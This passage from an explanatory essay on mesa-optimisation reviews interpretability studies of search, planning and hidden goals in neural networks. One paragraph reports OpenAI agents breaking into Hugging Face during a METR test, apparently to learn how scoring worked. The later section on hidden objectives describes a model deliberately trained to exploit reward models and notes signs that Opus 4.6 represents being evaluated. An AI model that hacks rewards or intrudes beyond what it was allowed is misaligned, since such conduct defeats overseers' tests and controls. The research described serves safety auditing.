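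The many forgotten checkmates favour the first reading, because an evaluation that took the predicted mate into account should not penalise the move that leads to it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the network may represent the mate only weakly or uncertainly. Sandmann and colleagues also say they can't describe how the network implements its preference for safety.

A better test would use pairs of positions in which the same piece makes the same sacrifice, but only one sacrifice leads to a forced mate. Researchers could first check that the network's look-ahead represents both continuations, then measure how much the final feed-forward step lowers each move's score. If a separate rule causes the reduction, it should be about the same in both positions. If the network is evaluating the continuation, the reduction should be much smaller before the mate. Researchers could also copy the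 look-ahead information from one position into the other just before that step. If the reduction changes to match the copied continuation, the late layers are using the look-ahead to evaluate the move. If it stays the same, a rule about sacrifices is overriding the look-ahead.

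## Planning and goals in language models

Leela's policy network picks a move in one forward pass, and the program around it can then search. A language model can also be part of a larger program, but unlike Leela's network, it generates each new token using the text it has already written as input. Optimisation could therefore happen within a forward pass, through the text the model writes, or in the surrounding program.

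| Place | What optimisation might look like there | What researchers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Layers compare several continuations before the next token | Activations and weights |
| Written reasoning | The model writes out an option, rejects it and tries another | The text, and the activations behind each token |
| Surrounding software | A program asks for ten plans, scores them and keeps the best | The code, the requests and the replies |

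The software is the easiest to read. Suppose a program asks a model for ten travel plans, then asks it to rate how cheap each one is, and books the plan with the best rating. Anyone can find the steps in the code that generate, score and select plans, and can give the search a new goal by changing "cheap" to "comfortable". The program is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even if the model inside it only follows learned rules. But people designed this search, so it isn't evidence that training produced a mesa-optimiser.

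### Finding a path in one forward pass

Small transformers trained to find paths show most clearly what a network can compute in a single forward pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million weights on trees of 16 nodes. Given a list of the tree's edges, a goal and the root, the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

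The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9, with 9 as the goal. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it, and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. The second layer looks up the parent of 9 and finds 7, the third finds 4, and the fourth finds 1, the root. The answer position now holds the whole path, so the network can write 4 as the next step.

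On this account, the attention head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that lies $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped these outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

$$\frac{L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss. With invented losses of 2.8 for random guessing, 0.1 for the intact network and 0.2 after the swap, the share is 96%. For paths of up to five steps, the real figure was close to 100%. This is strong evidence, because the swap would have done damage if the heads had carried anything else that the network needed.

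The network runs out of layers after five steps. For longer paths, it also runs the same procedure from other nodes, stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas, and joins them up. Overwriting those positions had a large effect on paths of more than five steps but none on paths of up to four. Even this tiny network combines an exact procedure with a heuristic, a fallback rule that favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

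The procedure is hardly a search, because each node in a tree has only one parent, which leaves only one route up from the goal.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by using graphs in which a node can have several edges leading in and several leading out. The network receives a start and a goal, and has to output the next node on a path between them. For each node, it stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets. If the set for node 1 contains 3, and the set for node 3 contains 5, then 5 joins the set for node 1. A set can double in size at each layer, so six layers could in principle grow it from one node to $2^6 = 64$. The researchers tested this account on 2,000 graphs. It explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and their method did not find the algorithm in an untrained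 one.

This is much closer to search. The network tests each of several possible next nodes for whether the goal can be reached from it, and outputs one that passes. As with the Sokoban network, it is debatable whether such a test counts as an objective. The goal is part of the input, so anyone can retarget the network by naming another node. Both path-finding networks repeat one operation in successive layers, which counts against the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that networks won't solve such problems by repeating one procedure.

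The networks learned this algorithm only from carefully chosen data. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps from the point where a wrong turn would matter. A network trained on these graphs did badly when it had to look five steps ahead, although its training data included some graphs that required this. Training on an even spread of distances, with graphs designed to make shortcuts useless, gave almost perfect results. This supports Vendrov's view that training favours search mainly where simple rules fail.

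A network trained on distances of up to 12 also worked at distances of 13 and 14, but not at longer ones. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the networks larger did not help.

### Searching in writing

Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were still harder for networks to learn when the steps were written down, even though each forward pass then had to find only one step. They trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every size of graph they tried, but extra weights did not make the larger graphs easier to learn.

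*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a more positive result for trees. It studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, using extra text in place of extra layers. The two results are compatible because each node in a tree has at most one parent, so there are no choices to make on the way up. Neither result sets a limit on today's large language models, because the networks studied are tiny and learn a single task from scratch.

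A large language model's written reasoning may look like a search without being the process that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, how it had added 36 and 59. It described adding the digits and carrying the one, but the circuit they traced has one pathway that puts the sum near 92 and another that makes it end in 5. When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an argument that leads there. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, cite this result as a sign that the answer can come before the reasoning.

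METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In August 2026, it inferred from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. This evidence does not establish whether the networks represented that aim internally and used it to compare actions, or whether learned habits produced the same messages and attacks.

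### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming couplets to see what a model prepares without writing it down. They trained a substitute for part of the language model Haiku that is easier to interpret. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to a single concept. They used it to trace which features led to a given word, then tested the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

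Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, rather than only when it reached the final word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led Haiku to write a line ending in "habit" instead.

They also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The injection seems to have done more than make Haiku more likely to say the word, because steering in the carrot couplet worked only at the line break, and in the poems the whole line changed to suit its new ending. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also helped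 to produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they found no plan, Haiku may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan.

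### How common planning is

The answer for other models depends on what counts as a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning only if it has a feature that points to a particular later word. Suppressing that feature early must remove the later word and also change both the next word and something in between. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test, and those for "habit" affected the output only just before that word.

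The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer programs. One task was to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. A feature for the "2" in $n+2$ was active before the formula began. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, Gemma wrote a program that didn't use the formula and gave wrong answers. On other tasks it improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

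Maar and colleagues looked for a planned sound rather than a planned word, and found planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For example, to change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with each sound and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new sound about as often as the model normally rhymed.

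A model could pass this test without planning. It might write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, and attend to the end of the first line only when it needs a rhyming word. Changing the activations at the end of the first line would still change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a circuit of this kind in the larger models of the open Qwen-3 family. Near the end of the second line, features that detect that the line is about to end make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

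A model would be planning if the words leading up to a rhyme prepared for it, but the evidence that they do is conflicting. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked models to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 towards a new rhyme and compared the line it wrote with its original line. The steered model was no more likely to complete the new line with the new rhyme than to complete the original line with it.

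Neither test is decisive. Maar and colleagues' result may be inflated, because a first line about the night can lead to a second about the sky, and so to "light", without any plan. Hanna and Ameisen's test could miss weak preparation, because their model could still use the steering and the first line to find the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that rhyme planning depends on model size. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested, probes could predict the rhyme better from the line break than from the words after it, but the smaller models showed no clear difference. The steering results in small models may therefore depend on the last word of the first line, which has the rhyme sound whether or not the model plans.

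Planning one word ahead is better established. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. Models with up to 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. In models with at least 4 billion weights, setting the features for "accountant" and similar words to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five corrected many failures.

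This might happen because the "accountant" features directly raise the score of "an". To check, the researchers changed these features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it normally passes through intermediate features that determine the article.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is rare in these models because ordinary training on text always supplies the correct next word, even when the model has predicted the wrong one. A model that fails to prepare for "an accountant" therefore never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does have to continue from its own output, so this training may encourage planning more. If so, results from small open models could understate how much larger models plan after extensive reinforcement learning.

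### Look-ahead, search or a goal?

Haiku's rhyming counts as look-ahead, since a representation of a later word helps to choose the present one, but it is weaker evidence of search. Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" together, but the rhyme alone could activate both, and Haiku could use the more strongly activated word without comparing the lines that each would lead to. An amortised optimiser, which has learned to propose suitable words directly, would show the same pattern. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) list amortised inference among the rival explanations that researchers should test against classical search algorithms, and complain that few studies investigate which algorithms language models use.

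Whether a planned word is a goal depends on the definition of "goal". The word acts as a target while the model writes one line, much like the stored number in the corridor rule. But an agent would choose its words for their effects. Suppose a user tells the model that a faulty printer removes the last word of every line. A model that chooses words for their effect on the reader should move the rhyme one word earlier, while one that has only learned the form of couplets should leave it at the end of the line. None of the rhyming experiments changes the effects of the text in this way.

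### Looking for hidden objectives

A more direct approach is to give a model an objective and see whether investigators can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three uncovered the objective. Their methods included interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

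Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this model with a new tool. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the researchers report the share of the variation that survives the round trip:

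$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The tools they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can score well and still be false, because this measure doesn't require the text to describe the activation correctly. The explanations sometimes invent details. One for a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check those themes by other means.

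One of their checks used the carrot couplet and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The steering worked about half the time, though some of the results were garbled. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house". So the explanation had described something that affects the line.

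In the audit, AI agents with access to the tool found the root cause of the trained model's behaviour more effectively than agents without it, and could do so even without the training data. The tool is useful for safety because it can reveal information that a model doesn't write down. In other tests, statements that Opus 4.6 was being evaluated appeared more often in explanations of its activations during evaluations than during real use.

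But finding a hidden objective in this sense doesn't show that the model has a mesa-objective. An auditor succeeds by correctly explaining why the model behaves as it does. The model might score possible answers by how highly a reward model would rate them, or it might have learned many separate heuristics that produce answers reward models happen to rate highly. An auditor could describe both as "exploits reward models". The researchers also knew the right answer in advance because they had planted the objective. Nobody can check an audit of an ordinary model in the same way.

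Another experiment comes closer to editing a goal. In a simplified setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edited explanation to change which responses Opus 4.6 represented as likely to earn a reward. As with the cheese in the maze network, the edit changes where the model represents the reward as being, not whether it pursues reward.

### The six findings in large language models

The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku give some support for *alternatives*. The same experiment partly supports *control*, because suppressing one candidate let the other determine the line. But *control* requires that scores determine which option is chosen, and nobody has shown that the strength of these features measures how good each ending would be.

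The "accountant" features show that Qwen-3 prepares for a word it is about to write, but not that it predicts what would follow from choosing a different one, so the experiments do not establish *consequences*. They also do not establish *a common standard*. The final scores for tokens don't count as one, for the same reason as with the arithmetic heuristics.

The evidence for *an editable goal* covers only the word planned for a single line. Injecting "green" redirected Haiku's line even when "green" didn't rhyme, so the edit replaced the planned word without giving Haiku a new standard for choosing one. To show that the standard can be edited, an experiment would have to make Haiku look for, say, words that alliterate, and then check that it chooses suitable ones in new poems.

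*Breadth* is the requirement furthest from being shown. Gemma-2-2B plans in some programs but not others. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and couplets, which they describe as piecemeal abilities without a unified mechanism. The path-finding networks of Saparov and colleagues come closer to meeting all six requirements than any of these language models, but only on graphs.
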